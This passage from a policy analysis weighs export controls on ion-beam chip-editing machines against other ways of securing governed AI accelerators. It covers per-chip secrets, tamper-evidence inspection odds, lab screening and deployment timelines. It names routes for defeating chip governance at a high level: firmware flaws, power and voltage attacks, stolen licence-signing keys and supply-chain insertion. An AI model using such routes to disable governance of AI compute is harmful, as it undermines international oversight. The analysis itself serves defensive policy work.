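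Defenders also need these machines. Petrie proposes taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips to catch hidden flaws that someone inserted during manufacture. Petrie and Aarne want outsiders to be able to check that the system has no secret means of surveillance or control. If governed chips ever enforced an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese inspectors would want to examine them with the equipment that these controls would deny them. A supplier could let the inspectors work in a laboratory in a neutral country, but that would show them how the chip works.

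The Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan also hold important parts of the semiconductor supply chain, so CSIS (2025) considers unilateral American action "only so effective". CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* found that allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List or of the American rules on foreign-made goods, though they can generally add some controls on chip equipment outside the multilateral lists. Several did so for chip-imaging SEMs, copying a control that cost their companies few sales. Dual-beams are a bigger business, so allies may be less willing to control them.

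Chinese substitutes would weaken controls over time, and a ban would encourage Chinese companies to develop the machines they don't yet sell. If they took five years to develop a usable circuit-edit FIB, the controls would help protect one or two generations of accelerators.

The most damaging objection is that an attacker may not need a focused ion beam. Ansari expects commercial firms to look for weak firmware and errors in how a chip checks its licence. He expects well-funded private groups to also use power analysis and voltage glitches, with equipment they can buy openly. Petrie points out that anyone who steals the keys that sign the licences can issue unlimited valid ones. Ansari regards a compromised supply chain as the worst threat from states, because a flaw inserted during design, packaging or manufacture affects a whole production run. Buyers can also avoid governed chips by renting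 computing power abroad or buying unrestricted accelerators.

A supporter of controls can reply that designers will gradually block the cheaper technical attacks, as they did with smartcards, so that attackers will have to rely on invasive ones. But on this argument the controls would not help for several years, while they would hurt Chinese buyers and foreign makers immediately.

### Other ways to the same end

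Giving each chip its own secret moves the attacker from case one towards case two. On the figures above, that raises the cost from $115 per chip to several thousand dollars, an increase that no export control on machines could achieve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of such per-chip identities as high and gives a timeline of one to three years. The secret could be a stored key or a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives a number from tiny accidental differences between chips. Makers would still have to test the code that all the chips share.

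Tamper evidence relies on somebody looking for it. If a fraction f of a country's declared chips carry marks of tampering, and inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If one chip in a hundred has been altered, 300 inspections would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, provided the marks are reliable. Those inspections would take far less effort than getting nine governments to agree on controls for FIBs. Ansari compares such inspections with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can't physically stop a state from diverting nuclear material but can make it likely that others find out.

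Methods that rely on inspection fail for smuggled chips, because inspectors don't see them. Those chips need an enclosure that destroys a key or blows fuses when someone breaks in. The enclosure also has to let out hundreds of watts of heat, survive ordinary maintenance and almost never trigger by mistake, since a false alarm could disable a $30,000 accelerator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warned that there was little evidence that such tamper-proofing works in practice.

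Export rules for chips might lead chipmakers to pay for this protection. According to CSIS, the original Senate version of the Chip Security Act would have let the Commerce Department require anti-tamper features within two years if it judged them appropriate. A proposal from rebuilding.tech would cut the number of chips that companies can ship to riskier countries under one licence exception, but let them ship up to the original limit of 1,700 if the chips had a "High Security" certificate. Makers would then have a commercial reason to pay for better protection. Petrie and Aarne suggest that buyers might tolerate a cost increase of about 5 per cent if regulation required it, which would provide $1,500 for protection on a $30,000 accelerator. By comparison, tripling machine prices would add about $2,000 per chip to an annual attacker's costs.

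Shared laboratories could ask who made a chip and why the customer wants it cut. This screening would cover rented machine time, which makes a class break cheap and which sales controls miss. A facility could start by adding a question to its sample form and refusing accelerators that arrive without the maker's consent. This would stop careless customers and leave a record of the others. It would not stop an insider working at night or someone who had already cut the chip out of its recognisable package, and a determined attacker could look for a country whose laboratories don't ask.

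Controls on skilled help would restrict the scarcest resource in case two. US export rules cover certain activities by Americans anywhere in the world, as Corporate Compliance Insights notes, and the Commerce Department has already used them to pull American engineers out of Chinese chip factories. It could write a similar rule against knowingly helping to disable a governance function. That rule would apply to an American consultant using a rented machine in Malaysia, which a control on machine sales can't do. It wouldn't bind Dutch, Japanese or Taiwanese specialists unless their governments adopted it, and China trains its own specialists.

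### When controls would add real cost

Export controls limit an attacker when the work (N chips at h hours each) exceeds the available machine time (M machines at H hours each). Suppose China could dedicate 100 suitable FIBs and run each for 7,000 hours a year, for a total of 700,000 hours. At 40 hours per chip, it could unlock 17,500 chips a year. The modelled estimate of 450,000 smuggled accelerators over two years is about 225,000 a year, so an attack that took more than about three hours per chip could not keep up with the smuggling. Without controls, China could buy another 470 machines for about $850 million and unlock 100,000 chips a year. It imported 300 TEMs in 2022, so an order for 470 FIBs, spread over two or three years, might be possible.

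The controls would prevent something like 80,000 accelerators a year from being unlocked only if several conditions held. Each chip would need its own secret or its own rewiring, with no shared flaw that software could exploit. The cheaper attacks on firmware, power supply and signing keys would have to fail. The United States, Japan, Germany and the Czech Republic, at least, would all have to restrict dual-beams good enough for these attacks, because a control on dedicated circuit-edit machines alone would leave substitutes on sale. Chinese makers would have to remain unable to supply hundreds of equivalent machines while the accelerators were still worth unlocking.

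Export controls make the most difference when an attack takes roughly a few hours to a few hundred hours per chip. Above that range, the attack is impractical with or without controls. If breaking a single chip gives the attacker everything they need, the case for controls doesn't apply, and the effort is better spent on improving the chip itself. Nobody has published a measurement of how long an attack on a real governed chip would take.

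Timing narrows the opportunity further. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in protection would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace the others in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work, which means between 2030 and 2034 if one started now. Chinese laboratories could keep buying FIBs until a control began, and a machine delivered in 2029 would probably still work well into the 2030s.
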